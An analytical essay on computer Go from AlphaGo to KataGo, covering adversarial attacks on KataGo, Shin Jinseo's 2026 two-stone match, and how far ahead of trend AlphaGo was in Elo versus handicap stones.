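AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which corresponds to a lead of 78 Elo points. This doesn't show that AlphaZero was stronger than the version trained for 40 days.

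DeepMind never released these programs, so outsiders couldn't test them. In late 2017 the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero to reproduce AlphaGo Zero from its published description, with volunteers generating the self-play games on their own computers. In May 2018 Facebook released another reimplementation, ELF OpenGo, which won about 98% of its games against the previous month's version of Leela Zero. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program also won 20–0 against four leading Korean professionals, including Shin Jinseo, although it ran on a single graphics processor with 50 seconds per move and the humans had no time limit.

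The ELF team found that their superhuman program was slow to learn ladders, which every club player can read, and never mastered them completely.

KataGo has been the leading open program for most of this period. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by David Wu, reports that it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. KataGo learned so efficiently partly because it got more information from each game. AlphaGo Zero's value output was trained only to predict the winner, while KataGo also learned to predict the final score and who would own each of the 361 points. When Black lost a game because its stones in one corner died, KataGo's training data included the loss of that corner as well as the result.

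Predicting the score also makes KataGo better at handicap games. A program that considers only wins and losses rates moves almost equally when it is far behind, and may play pointless ones. KataGo can still choose the move that loses by less until its opponent makes mistakes.

Volunteers have generated KataGo's training games since late 2020, and its networks have become larger. In 2026 the program gained support for transformers, the network design used in large language models. Its developers consider transformers much stronger for the same amount of computation.

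The project's website rates these networks only from their games against one another, so no outside results correct for self-play inflation. If each of 100 successive networks beats the one before in 60% of games, the last one ends up about 7,000 points above the starting point. If half of each gain came from exploiting the previous network's habits, the real improvement against other opponents would be 3,500 points, and games among these networks would not reveal the difference. A recent network's provisional rating of 14,156 comes from such a chain of comparisons.

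### Programs trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo, used that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies, and learned from the moves that won.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo won by exploiting the scoring rules. Under the rules used for computer games, dead stones stay on the board unless they are captured. The adversary left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed because it evaluated the game as won, and the adversary won because those stones were still on the board when the score was counted. Many Go players thought that this hardly counted, so Wang and colleagues protected KataGo against it and trained a new adversary.

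The new adversary exploits a real weakness in KataGo's play. It makes a small living group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses dozens of stones at once. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Amateur players beat the adversary easily.

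People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program using moves that Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* calls "absurd". If these games were treated as ordinary results, Pelrine would rate about 460 points above the program.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. Each defence worked well against the attacks it was designed for, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, winning 91% of games against the KataGo version trained on these positions, 81% against a version trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against a transformer-based program. Most of the new attacks again involved rings of stones.

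No list of Elo ratings can represent these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Any set of ratings will badly mispredict at least one of these matchups. KataGo's rating is still a good guide to how it does against people who play normally, but not to how it does in its worst positions, which opponents in the rating pool seldom look for.

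### Shin Jinseo against KataGo, July 2026

Ten years after the Lee Sedol match, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, taking two handicap stones in each.

| Date | Winner | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July 2026 | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July 2026 | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

The time limits also favoured Shin. According to ITHome's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, Shin had five hours per game and then one 30-second period. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), it also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. In the second game, which lasted about 4 hours 50 minutes, KataGo therefore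 had at most 48 minutes for its 145 or so moves.

The handicap gave Shin an 18.5-point starting lead and an estimated 99% chance of winning. In the first game, KataGo opened with unexpected moves. Shin's estimated chance began to fall after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102. Such estimates come from a program's self-play and assume that both sides will play equally well from that point, so a 99% estimate did not guarantee a win for a human facing KataGo.

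Shin changed plan for the second game and played a very long standard sequence in the lower right corner. It lasted until move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, leaving Shin's estimated chance of winning still at 99%. The weaker player can't go wrong while following a known sequence, and the filled corner left KataGo less room to catch up. At move 160 Shin cut off some white stones in the centre, which increased his lead from six points to eight but complicated the position. His estimated chance dropped as low as 89% before he found the right continuation. Shin said afterwards that at one point he had thought he was losing.

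The third game had little fighting. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin had announced he would avoid battles and hold on to territory. He attacked once, at move 80, to build up a large area from the top side into the centre, and then played carefully to the end. The prize was 250 million won, including game fees, and a car.

Few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the match. According to Guancha, Yonhap reported that a single win would have counted as a success, and Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had previously dominated professionals who received a two-stone handicap.

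PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) somewhat overstates the win by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which Pelrine had already done. Cheon's Korean report, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026), more carefully describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with two handicap stones.

Professionals had won some earlier two-stone games against other programs and lost others. Tencent's program FineArt gave Ke Jie two stones in an online game in January 2018 and won in 77 moves. Lee Sedol won one two-stone game against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019 and lost another. Shin had lost to HanDol in January 2019, aged 18, and told Aju News that it would be "a little difficult" for his generation of professionals to win.

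### Why two stones were enough

Wedd counts a two-stone handicap as one and a half stones. Shin's 2–1 win therefore suggests that KataGo was about one and a half stones stronger than Shin, or slightly less, under the match conditions.

The ratings suggest a far bigger gap. KataGo and AlphaGo Zero never met, but after years of further training KataGo is very probably at least as strong. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is about 1,330 points above Shin's, which is roughly 3,850 on goratings.org. Labelle's highest estimate of a stone's value, 302 points for professionals, makes this handicap worth about 450. Shin would still be 880 points behind, with a 0.6% chance of winning each game, and would win two games out of three about once in 8,600 matches. KataGo's own rating scale makes that result even less likely. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a discrepancy this large, even with a sample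 of only three games.

Part of the answer is that handicap stones and Elo points measure different things. Handicaps depend on how many points one player gains on the other over a game, while Elo depends on how reliably that happens. KataGo evidently made up more than its 18.5-point deficit in the first game, then 14 points of it in the second and 7 in the third. If it gains 15 points on average, how often Shin would win an even game depends on how much the gain varies from game to game, here given as a standard deviation.

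| Variation | Shin's chance with an 18.5-point lead | Shin's chance in an even game | Gap in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 76% | 0.1% | 1,150 |
| 7 points | 69% | 1.6% | 715 |
| 10 points | 64% | 6.7% | 460 |

All three rows are consistent with a 2–1 result, but the Elo gap in the top row is two and a half times the gap in the bottom row. A stone is worth more Elo between players whose results vary less, so a human who is one or two stones weaker than a program may almost never beat it in an even game.

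This probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Labelle's figure for professionals, that one point of komi changes 3.1% of results, implies a variation of about 13 points between two equal professionals. If each contributes half of the variance, one professional against a nearly perfect opponent would vary by about nine points, which is close to the bottom row. Shin probably plays more steadily than a typical professional, especially with five hours to think, so his figure may be lower, but it would have to be under five points to reach 1,330.

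The rest is probably inflation in the programs' ratings. The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol limit how large that inflation can be at the lower end of DeepMind's scale. The ratings of Master and AlphaGo Zero are still based mainly on games against other versions of AlphaGo, and Master's 60–0 record against professionals confirms a lead of only about 500 points.

Time made a smaller difference. Giving KataGo five hours instead of 48 minutes would have let it search about six times as much, which is between two and three doublings. Even at 100 points per doubling, the middle of the range for Pachi in 2012, this would add about 260 points, and the gain is probably smaller for a program with such a good network. Shin's extra time may have mattered more, because he could check a dangerous position for many minutes, which Master's online opponents could not do.

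Human players have also improved. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* describes Shin as studying extensively with AI, and he has led the goratings.org list since 2019. His rating is about 250 points above that of the best players of 2016. This may understate his progress because goratings.org is also a closed pool, and if all professionals learn from the same programs and improve together, their relative ratings do not change. Some of the apparent gap between Shin and the programs may therefore be improvement that the human scale did not measure.

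KataGo also wasn't playing in the way most likely to beat him. Its search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as KataGo itself would, so by default it doesn't choose a slightly worse move because a human would probably answer it wrongly. This is a disadvantage when KataGo is 18.5 points behind and the opponent is avoiding complications. Chess programs had the same limitation when they started without a knight, and strong grandmasters could usually win by simplifying the position. Developers then trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open program descended from Leela Zero, specifically for such games, and these versions have beaten grandmasters.

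## How many years of progress AlphaGo represented

KataGo is a stone or two stronger than the best human, judging by its two-stone games against Shin Jinseo. In 2017, DeepMind's Elo ratings already put AlphaGo Zero about 1,600 points above the best humans. Estimates of how far AlphaGo was ahead of earlier progress depend mostly on which of these measurements they use.

### The calculation

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technology trends to help forecast AI, has a standard way of measuring sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as

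years ahead of trend = gain / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that had been growing by two units per year, then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that had passed puts the jump 95 years ahead of trend. The investigation classifies a jump of 10 to 100 years as moderate and one of more than 100 years as large.

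The researchers measure elapsed time from the last data point, so a sudden catch-up after a pause in progress does not count as a jump. They choose the earlier period that seems to fit best and take the average rate between its first and last points. They accept a faster rate as the new trend only when a second fast step confirms the first. They call a jump "robust" if they judge that the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to be a clear departure from it.

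The published list of completed cases covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess, but not Go. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best chess program's rating never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump was four years' worth, in 2008, when the Swedish rating list also moved some programs to faster computers. AI Impacts' list of suggested projects, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, calls recent Go programs, adjusted for hardware, a "particularly important" case to check.

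### Estimates for Go

The starting point is March 2012, when Zen reached 6 dan on KGS and beat a 9 dan professional with a four-stone handicap. Wedd counts that handicap as three and a half stones, so the best programs were about that far below a top professional.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was about one and a half stones below the top professionals. Fan, a 2 dan professional, ranks a little over two stones below a 9 dan, and AlphaGo's rating was about one stone above his. This fits Lee Sedol's remark that he could give that version one or two stones. The version that beat Lee was roughly level with the top professionals. AlphaGo Zero never played handicap games against humans, but KataGo, which is very probably at least as strong, was about one and a half stones above Shin. The gains since 2012 are therefore about 2 stones for the version that beat Fan, 3.5 for the version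 that beat Lee and 5 for AlphaGo Zero, though any of these could be wrong by a stone.

The Elo comparison starts from Crazy Stone's 1,929 points on DeepMind's scale. This assumes that the best programs of 2012 were about as strong as the Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested in 2015. The end points are the ratings of 3,144, 3,739 and 5,185 in the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues.

Each gain can then be compared with three earlier rates:

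- Over several decades, programs gained about one stone per year, or roughly 200 Elo points.
- From 2006 to 2012, they rose from 5 or 6 kyu to 6 dan, about 1.75 stones per year. On DeepMind's scale, the difference between GNU Go and Crazy Stone gives 250 points per year.
- From 2012 to 2015, they gained at most a quarter of a stone per year, or 57 Elo points.

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol represented a gain of 3.5 stones since March 2012. At the long-run rate of one stone per year, that equals 3.5 years of progress. Four years had passed, so the program was half a year behind the trend.

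AlphaGo Zero's gain of 3,256 Elo points (5,185 − 1,929) equals 16.3 years of progress at the same long-run rate of 200 points per year. DeepMind published the program 5.6 years after March 2012, so it was 10.7 years ahead of that trend.

| Version | Gain | Years since March 2012 | Years ahead, long-run rate | Years ahead, 2006–2012 rate | Years ahead, 2012–2015 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | 2 stones | 3.6 | −1.6 | −2.5 | at least 4.4 |
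| Fan Hui | 1,215 Elo | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 | at least 17.7 |
| Lee Sedol | 3.5 stones | 4.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | at least 10.0 |
| Lee Sedol | 1,810 Elo | 4.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 | at least 27.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5 stones | 5.6 | −0.6 | −2.7 | at least 14.4 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,256 Elo | 5.6 | 10.7 | 7.4 | at least 51.5 |

The estimates run from almost three years behind the trend to more than fifty years ahead of it. The last column deserves the least weight because it divides by a rate that may have been close to zero, and the number of years grows without limit as that rate approaches zero. It also treats a stall of under four years as the normal pace, although programs had stalled before and then improved quickly. From 2006 to 2015, a period with both fast and slow years, programs gained an average of about 1.1 stones per year, close to the long-run rate.

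Measured in Elo, the same average is below 200 points per year. GNU Go and Crazy Stone are 1,498 points apart on DeepMind's scale, or about 155 points per year over almost ten years. At this rate, AlphaGo Zero was 15 years ahead instead of 11.

The starting date matters too. Treating 2015 as the last data point, because DeepMind tested Crazy Stone then, adds 3.6 years to every estimate at a given rate. Measured in stones, AlphaGo Zero would then be three years ahead of the long-run trend. AI Impacts counts from the last improvement if its data are a list of records, but from the previous year if they are yearly ratings, as in chess. Either choice is defensible for Go.

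AI Impacts also measures each new data point against the one before it, and the AlphaGo project produced four of them.

| Version | Date | Elo gain on the previous record | Years of progress at 200 Elo per year | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | October 2015 | 1,215 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 595 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Master | January 2017 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
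| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The steps add up to the same 10.7 years, but no single step is close to ten. AI Impacts' definition, read strictly, requires ten years of progress on one occasion, so Go had several quick steps but no moderate discontinuity. This reading seems to understate how abrupt AlphaGo's progress was, since one team made all four steps in two years. If DeepMind had revealed no results until October 2017, the same progress would have counted as one jump of more than ten years.

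### Stones, Elo and the shape of the curve

The best-known chart of AlphaGo's progress is a bar chart that Google DeepMind (2017) published with AlphaGo Zero. It shows Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo points and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000. The bars would differ much less in height if the chart measured strength in handicap stones.

In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten compares the Elo scale for chess with an equivalent he calls ExpElo. ExpElo predicts the same results from the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. If a program gains 200 Elo points every year, its Elo rating rises in a straight line, while its ExpElo rating multiplies by about 3.2 every year. The same record can therefore look steady or explosive depending on the scale, even though the predictions are identical.

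That conversion does not affect the years-ahead calculation, as long as the researcher treats the ExpElo curve as exponential. Converting stones to Elo changes the result, because a stone is worth more Elo points between stronger players. By Labelle's estimates, a program that gained one stone per year would gain twice as many Elo points per year at professional level as among weaker amateurs.

This explains only part of AlphaGo's jump. A gain of 3,256 Elo points over five stones is about 650 points per stone, more than twice the highest of Labelle's estimates. The evidence from the Shin match suggests that the difference arises partly because a stone is worth far more at superhuman level and partly because DeepMind's ratings exaggerate the gain.

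Felten prefers Elo for chess because the US Chess Federation divides its players into classes of equal width in Elo points. By the same reasoning, stones are the natural unit for Go, whose ranks are one stone apart. A reader of the post objected that game results only show who is better than whom, so any numbers assigned to players are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess. The objection is weaker for Go because a handicap stone is worth about 14 points on the board, so the handicap that makes a game even measures how far apart two players are as well as which one is stronger.

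Handicap stones measure how much better a program plays, and Elo measures how reliably it wins, so neither scale is the correct one for every purpose. The question of when programs would beat the best humans depends only on when the two become equally strong, and the scales disagree much less at that level than they do about AlphaGo Zero.

### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, argued about AlphaGo in a written discussion in September 2021. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps.

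By Christiano's account, programs gained about one stone per year from 1980 to 2015 and reached 4 or 5 dan in 2012. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger. Greater computing power during play explained one of those stones, so that version was roughly on schedule. AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, then added about eight stones. That put programs seven to ten stones ahead of trend, and he attributed about three of those stones to computing power. He suggested that programs were six years ahead of schedule, then settled on five because DeepMind's Elo ratings probably overstated the margin.

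He soon revised this estimate using Elo ratings. DeepMind equated one stone with 230 points, and he thought programs had been gaining about 200 points per year. DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At that rate, it had made 16 years of progress in five, putting it 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware during play and some more because self-play ratings exaggerate gains, which left seven to nine years. He then gave ten years as his best overall guess and agreed that this was a lot more than five. He did not calculate this final increase, but added that he had also understated how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol's level.

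The two versions use almost the same evidence. At 230 points per stone, 3,200 points make 14 stones instead of the 12 or 13 in his first version, and 200 points per year is 0.87 stones instead of one. These small changes raise the estimate from about 7.5 years to 11 before any deductions. The estimate is therefore too sensitive to its assumptions to establish whether AlphaGo was above or below a ten-year threshold.

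Christiano's rate of 200 points per year is reasonable for dan-level programs. His figure of 3,200 points for the gap is less well supported, and it can now be checked against the match of July 2026. On the KGS and European scales, about 900 to 970 Elo points separate an amateur 5 dan from a top professional. Shin is rated about 250 points above the best players of 2016. KataGo's advantage over Shin in an even game would be between 460 and 1,150 points, depending on how much results vary from game to game. These three differences add up to between about 1,600 and 2,400 points.

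At 200 points per year, this equals 8 to 12 years of progress. Subtracting the 5.6 years to October 2017 puts AlphaGo Zero about two and a half to six years ahead of trend, before any deduction for computing power. KataGo's years of further training would make this estimate too high for AlphaGo Zero, while its limit of 20 seconds per move against Shin would make it too low. The estimate also rests on only three games. But it would have to be far too low for the full 3,200 points to be right, and Christiano's first answer now looks better than his last.

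### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress and considered Elo the obvious choice. He worried that someone had searched the record in hindsight for a scale on which AlphaGo seemed predictable, and asked how progress in chess would look if people measured it in pawn handicaps.

The table supports his point that the scale matters. AlphaGo Zero was slightly behind the long-run trend in stones but almost 11 years ahead in Elo. However, the use of stones as a measure predates AlphaGo. Go players have long used them to set handicaps, and Christiano replied that the graph he relied on dated from 2014. He also explained that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, so his estimate did not benefit from the compression Yudkowsky suspected.

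Professional ranks are closer together than amateur ranks in Elo as well as in stones, which Yudkowsky had also asked about. The seven ranks between Fan Hui and the top professionals average 80 to 100 Elo points each, compared with 226 per amateur dan rank on KGS.

His second objection was that the step from amateur 5 dan to the top of the professional scale was an enormous leap for four years. Very few people who reach 5 dan ever become top professionals, but such a leap was not unusual for programs, which had also taken four years to rise six ranks, from 2 kyu in 2007 to 5 dan in 2011. By KGS's values, those six ranks are worth at least 1,100 Elo points, more than the 900 to 970 between a 5 dan and a top professional. The later leap was exceptional only on DeepMind's scale, which puts the gap between a 5 dan and a top professional at 1,840 points.

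He also doubted that programs had been 5 dan, and wondered whether the claim depended on fast games. Some of the KGS ranks did depend on fast games, but Zen also held 5 dan in slower games by January 2012. In both the 2013 and the 2014 Densei-sen, programs split their four-stone games with a 9 dan professional. An amateur 6 dan beat Crazy Stone and Zen 3–1 each with an hour per player, which is close to the expected result against programs of about 5 dan. If the programs were one rank weaker, AlphaGo's gain would rise by one stone, and each estimate based on the long-run rate would rise by one year.

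Yudkowsky was also surprised by the claim that AlphaGo Zero had gained eight stones over the first AlphaGo. He would not have been shocked if even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. If the claim meant handicap stones, his doubt looks justified, because the gain would have put AlphaGo Zero more than six stones above the best humans, whereas KataGo lost two of three games when it gave Shin two stones.

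Yudkowsky also argues that having most of AlphaGo's ingredients does not give a program most of its strength. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he writes that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

The networks that Clark and Storkey published in 2014 played at 4 or 5 kyu without search, far below Zen, so they did not change the record. But there were programs of intermediate strength between these networks and AlphaGo. Darkforest reached 5 dan on KGS within about a year, and DeepMind's own version with a policy network and playouts, but no value network, was rated halfway between Crazy Stone and the full AlphaGo. That version was the second-best combination of parts DeepMind tested in 2015, 474 Elo points weaker than the full AlphaGo, or about two years of progress.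 A curve of all these versions would be much smoother than the curve of public records.

### "At least a decade away"

The claim that AlphaGo came ten years early goes back mostly to DeepMind. Silver and colleagues wrote that a win over a professional without a handicap was "previously believed to be at least a decade away". On 27 January 2016, Yudkowsky took this to mean that AlphaGo had beaten the trend by at least ten years. But Silver and colleagues were describing what people had believed, which is different from a trend.

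The statement is also weak evidence of what they believed in 2015, because the three works Silver and colleagues cite for it date from 2000, 2002 and 2014. The first two appeared before Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and a ten-year forecast from 2002 would have ended in 2012. The only recent source is the 2014 *Wired* article, in which Coulom guessed "maybe ten years". AlphaGo arrived more than eight years earlier than he guessed. However, its win over Fan Hui was not early relative to a gain of one stone per year from March 2012, since a 2 dan professional is only about one stone stronger than an amateur 6 dan.

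Brundage examined the question on 8 March 2016, the day before Lee's first game. Going by programs' published results, he thought AlphaGo might have arrived a few years early. He doubted that any extrapolation would have put it ten or more years away, and thought people should have expected faster progress once a large team with a lot of hardware took up the problem.

His judgement holds up well for the version he was writing about. At the long-run rate, the Fan Hui version was 2.5 years ahead in Elo and slightly behind in stones. At the slower rate after 2012, it was only about four years ahead in stones, but at least 18 years ahead in Elo. Brundage also quotes Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, who called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength". Both can be right, because AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than any rival in DeepMind's tests, but much of that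 gain was progress the old trend would have produced since 2012 if it had continued.

Brundage could not take into account how quickly AlphaGo would keep improving. Most of the 10.7 years in the Elo estimate come from the three later versions.

### Was 2006 a comparable break?

Silver and colleagues call MCTS the previous major breakthrough in computer Go. Like AlphaGo, MCTS ended a period of slow progress, so the two are easy to compare if each count starts when the slow period ended.

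From 2006 to 2009, programs gained five to seven stones. The long-run trend is one stone a year, so a gain of six stones put them three years ahead of it. From October 2015 to October 2017, they gained about five stones, assuming the best programs had not improved since 2012. That gain also put them three years ahead, so by this measure the two breaks from the trend were the same size.

AlphaGo's gain in Elo was much larger than the gain computer Go made in the three years to the end of 2009, when the best programs were at 1 or 2 dan. On DeepMind's scale, Pachi, a 2 dan program, is 867 points above GNU Go. At 200 points per year, that is 4.3 years of progress in three years, which put the 2009 programs little more than one year ahead of that rate. AlphaGo Zero, counted from October 2015, was 14 years ahead.

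The evidence for the gain from MCTS after 2006 is better than the evidence for AlphaGo's, because MCTS programs earned their KGS ranks in many games against many people, while AlphaGo's gain was measured in a few matches and in games between its own versions. Over the range of strength that could be tested against humans, MCTS improved programs at least as much as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo drew far more attention because it took programs past the best humans, while MCTS had taken them from middling to strong amateur level.

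Together, the two breaks also made that crossing happen earlier. A program at 6 kyu in 2006 needed 14 stones to reach the top of the professional scale. At one stone per year, it would have got there in 2020, but AlphaGo did so in 2016, four years early. Grace dates the crossing to 2017, after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, which makes it three years early.

### A higher level or a steeper slope

After some of the jumps on AI Impacts' list, progress continued at a faster rate than before. The record for the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees per year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees per year afterwards. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour per year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards.

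Between October 2015 and October 2017, AlphaGo gained 2,041 points on DeepMind's rating scale, or about 1,000 per year, which is five times the rate before AlphaGo. Measured in handicap stones, it gained about three over the same two years, which is only one and a half times the earlier rate.

The faster pace did not last, at least in games against humans. FineArt beat Ke Jie at two stones in January 2018, and KataGo did not win its match against Shin at the same handicap in July 2026. If programs had kept gaining one stone per year after FineArt's win, Shin would have needed about nine stones, even if he is one stone stronger than Ke Jie was. The programs, computers and time limits differed, but those differences could hardly account for a seven-stone gap. Against professionals, programs have therefore improved more slowly since 2018 than they did in the 1990s.

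One possible reason is that little room for improvement remains. Felten illustrates this with chess. Suppose a program makes only one imperfect move every two games. It plays perfectly in the other half of its games and scores 50% in those against a perfect opponent, so it scores at least 25% overall. The perfect player can then be no more than about 200 Elo points stronger. For this reason, Felten expected at the time that chess ratings would level off within a few years.

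Nobody has measured an error rate like this for the best Go programs, so their distance from perfect play is unknown. KataGo's losses to adversaries prove that they do not play perfectly. But in ordinary games, a program close to perfect could gain very few additional points on the board, even if its rating against its own earlier versions kept rising.

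## How much of the gain was computing power

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program in DeepMind's tournament, ran on 32 processors and had a rating 1,211 points lower. Some of that gap came from AlphaGo's hardware rather than its better methods.

Computing power helped AlphaGo choose moves during a game (playing compute) and helped DeepMind train its networks beforehand (training compute). DeepMind also had a large collection of games and a much bigger team than other Go projects. Playing compute is the easiest of these advantages to measure, because DeepMind ran the same program on many different machines.

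### AlphaGo on smaller and larger machines

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo at most two seconds per move in these tests. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the number of graphics processors.

| Processors | Graphics processors | Elo | Gain on previous row | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | | |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 | 557 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 | 112 |
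| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 | 40 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 47 | 16 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 142 | 176 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 61 | 94 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 28 | 42 |

(The ratings of 2,890 and 3,140 also appear in the tournament against other programs, which allowed five seconds per move. DeepMind presumably used them to put both tests on one scale, so comparisons between this table and Crazy Stone's rating are slightly uncertain.)

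The second graphics processor added 557 points, more than half of the whole range. AlphaGo normally used two graphics processors for the policy network and six for the value network. With only one, the networks had to share it, and AlphaGo's 40 search threads, which explore the tree in parallel, probably sent it far more positions than it could evaluate. The gap also showed in direct games, where the version with one processor won only 5% against the version with two.

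Moving from one machine to a cluster brought little at first. The smallest cluster had eight times as many graphics processors, but it ran 12 search threads instead of 40, and its machines had to send positions to one another over a network. AlphaGo gained 430 points in going from two graphics processors to 280, which is just over seven doublings, for an average of 60 points per doubling. Pachi, which relied on playouts, had gained about 50 points per doubling at the high end of its range.

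If a program gained 120 Elo points per doubling of hardware, its odds of winning would grow in proportion to its hardware. At 60 points, doubling the hardware multiplies the odds by only 1.4. The table supports the blogger srconstantin's conclusion, drawn from DeepMind's hardware tests, that exponential growth in hardware produces linear or even slower growth in Elo. srconstantin also sums up progress in games as getting out what you put in, which is too generous for AlphaGo unless the average gain per doubling includes the jump from one graphics processor to two.

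### Brundage's argument

The day before Lee Sedol's first game against AlphaGo, Brundage argued that hardware explained much of the program's apparent jump in strength. DeepMind's main chart compared Crazy Stone and Zen with a version of AlphaGo that used eight graphics processors. He pointed out that with one processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than them, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen. He thought AlphaGo was probably still an improvement on equal hardware, but by far less than comparing AlphaGo on its cluster with the older programs on their own machines suggested. He also proposed keeping separate records for programs built by small teams with little computing power and programs built by large teams with a lot of it.

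His comparison uses the row of the table least favourable to AlphaGo. Even in that row, AlphaGo was 252 points above Crazy Stone, although Crazy Stone had five seconds per move. That lead is more than one KGS rank and implies an 81% win rate. With a second graphics processor, the lead was 809 points. Two graphics processors fit in a desktop computer, so AlphaGo was much stronger than its rivals even on modest hardware, as long as that hardware could run both networks properly.

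MoGo used 800 cores in 2008 and Pachi used 1,408 in 2011, but neither came close to professional strength. AlphaGo's cluster was exceptional mainly for its graphics processors. Brundage also wrote that a brief search had found no other program on more than about 36 processors, but that search missed both MoGo and Pachi.

DeepMind could announce AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016 partly because it had a cluster. The single-machine version had almost the same rating as Fan Hui, so it would have had about a 45% chance of winning a five-game match. The cluster raised that to 93%. With two graphics processors, the chance would have been about 13%. Most of AlphaGo's lead over other programs, however, did not depend on a cluster.

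Brundage also extended the hardware trend to five minutes per move, roughly what he expected in the match against Lee. This gave a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's level, without any improvement to the program. But each player had two hours for about 100 moves, or a little over a minute per move, which lowers the estimate to about 3,400. DeepMind measured the March version at 3,739 with only five seconds per move. Most of the improvement since October must have come from larger networks, longer training, better training games and faster chips.

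### Strong play on little hardware

AlphaGo played well even with little computing power during play, which suggests that playing compute was not the main reason for its strength. Its policy network alone, choosing each move without looking ahead, had a rating of 1,517, which was 219 points above Pachi's. It needed about five milliseconds per move, a thousandth of the time the other programs had. However, it won only 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, which contradicts Brundage's statement that AlphaGo outperformed all existing systems "even without MCTS". A version without playouts did beat every rival, but it still searched a tree.

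By 2017, a network could do much better on its own. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rate the final network at 3,055 without search, when it evaluated only one position per move. That is 1,126 points above Crazy Stone. The old trend of 200 points per year would have produced almost exactly this gain between March 2012 and October 2017, so search provided all of AlphaGo Zero's strength above that trend.

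Even with search, AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), while the version that beat Lee used 48. At 60 points per doubling of computing power, using a twelfth as many chips should have lowered its rating by about 215 points, but it was 1,446 points stronger.

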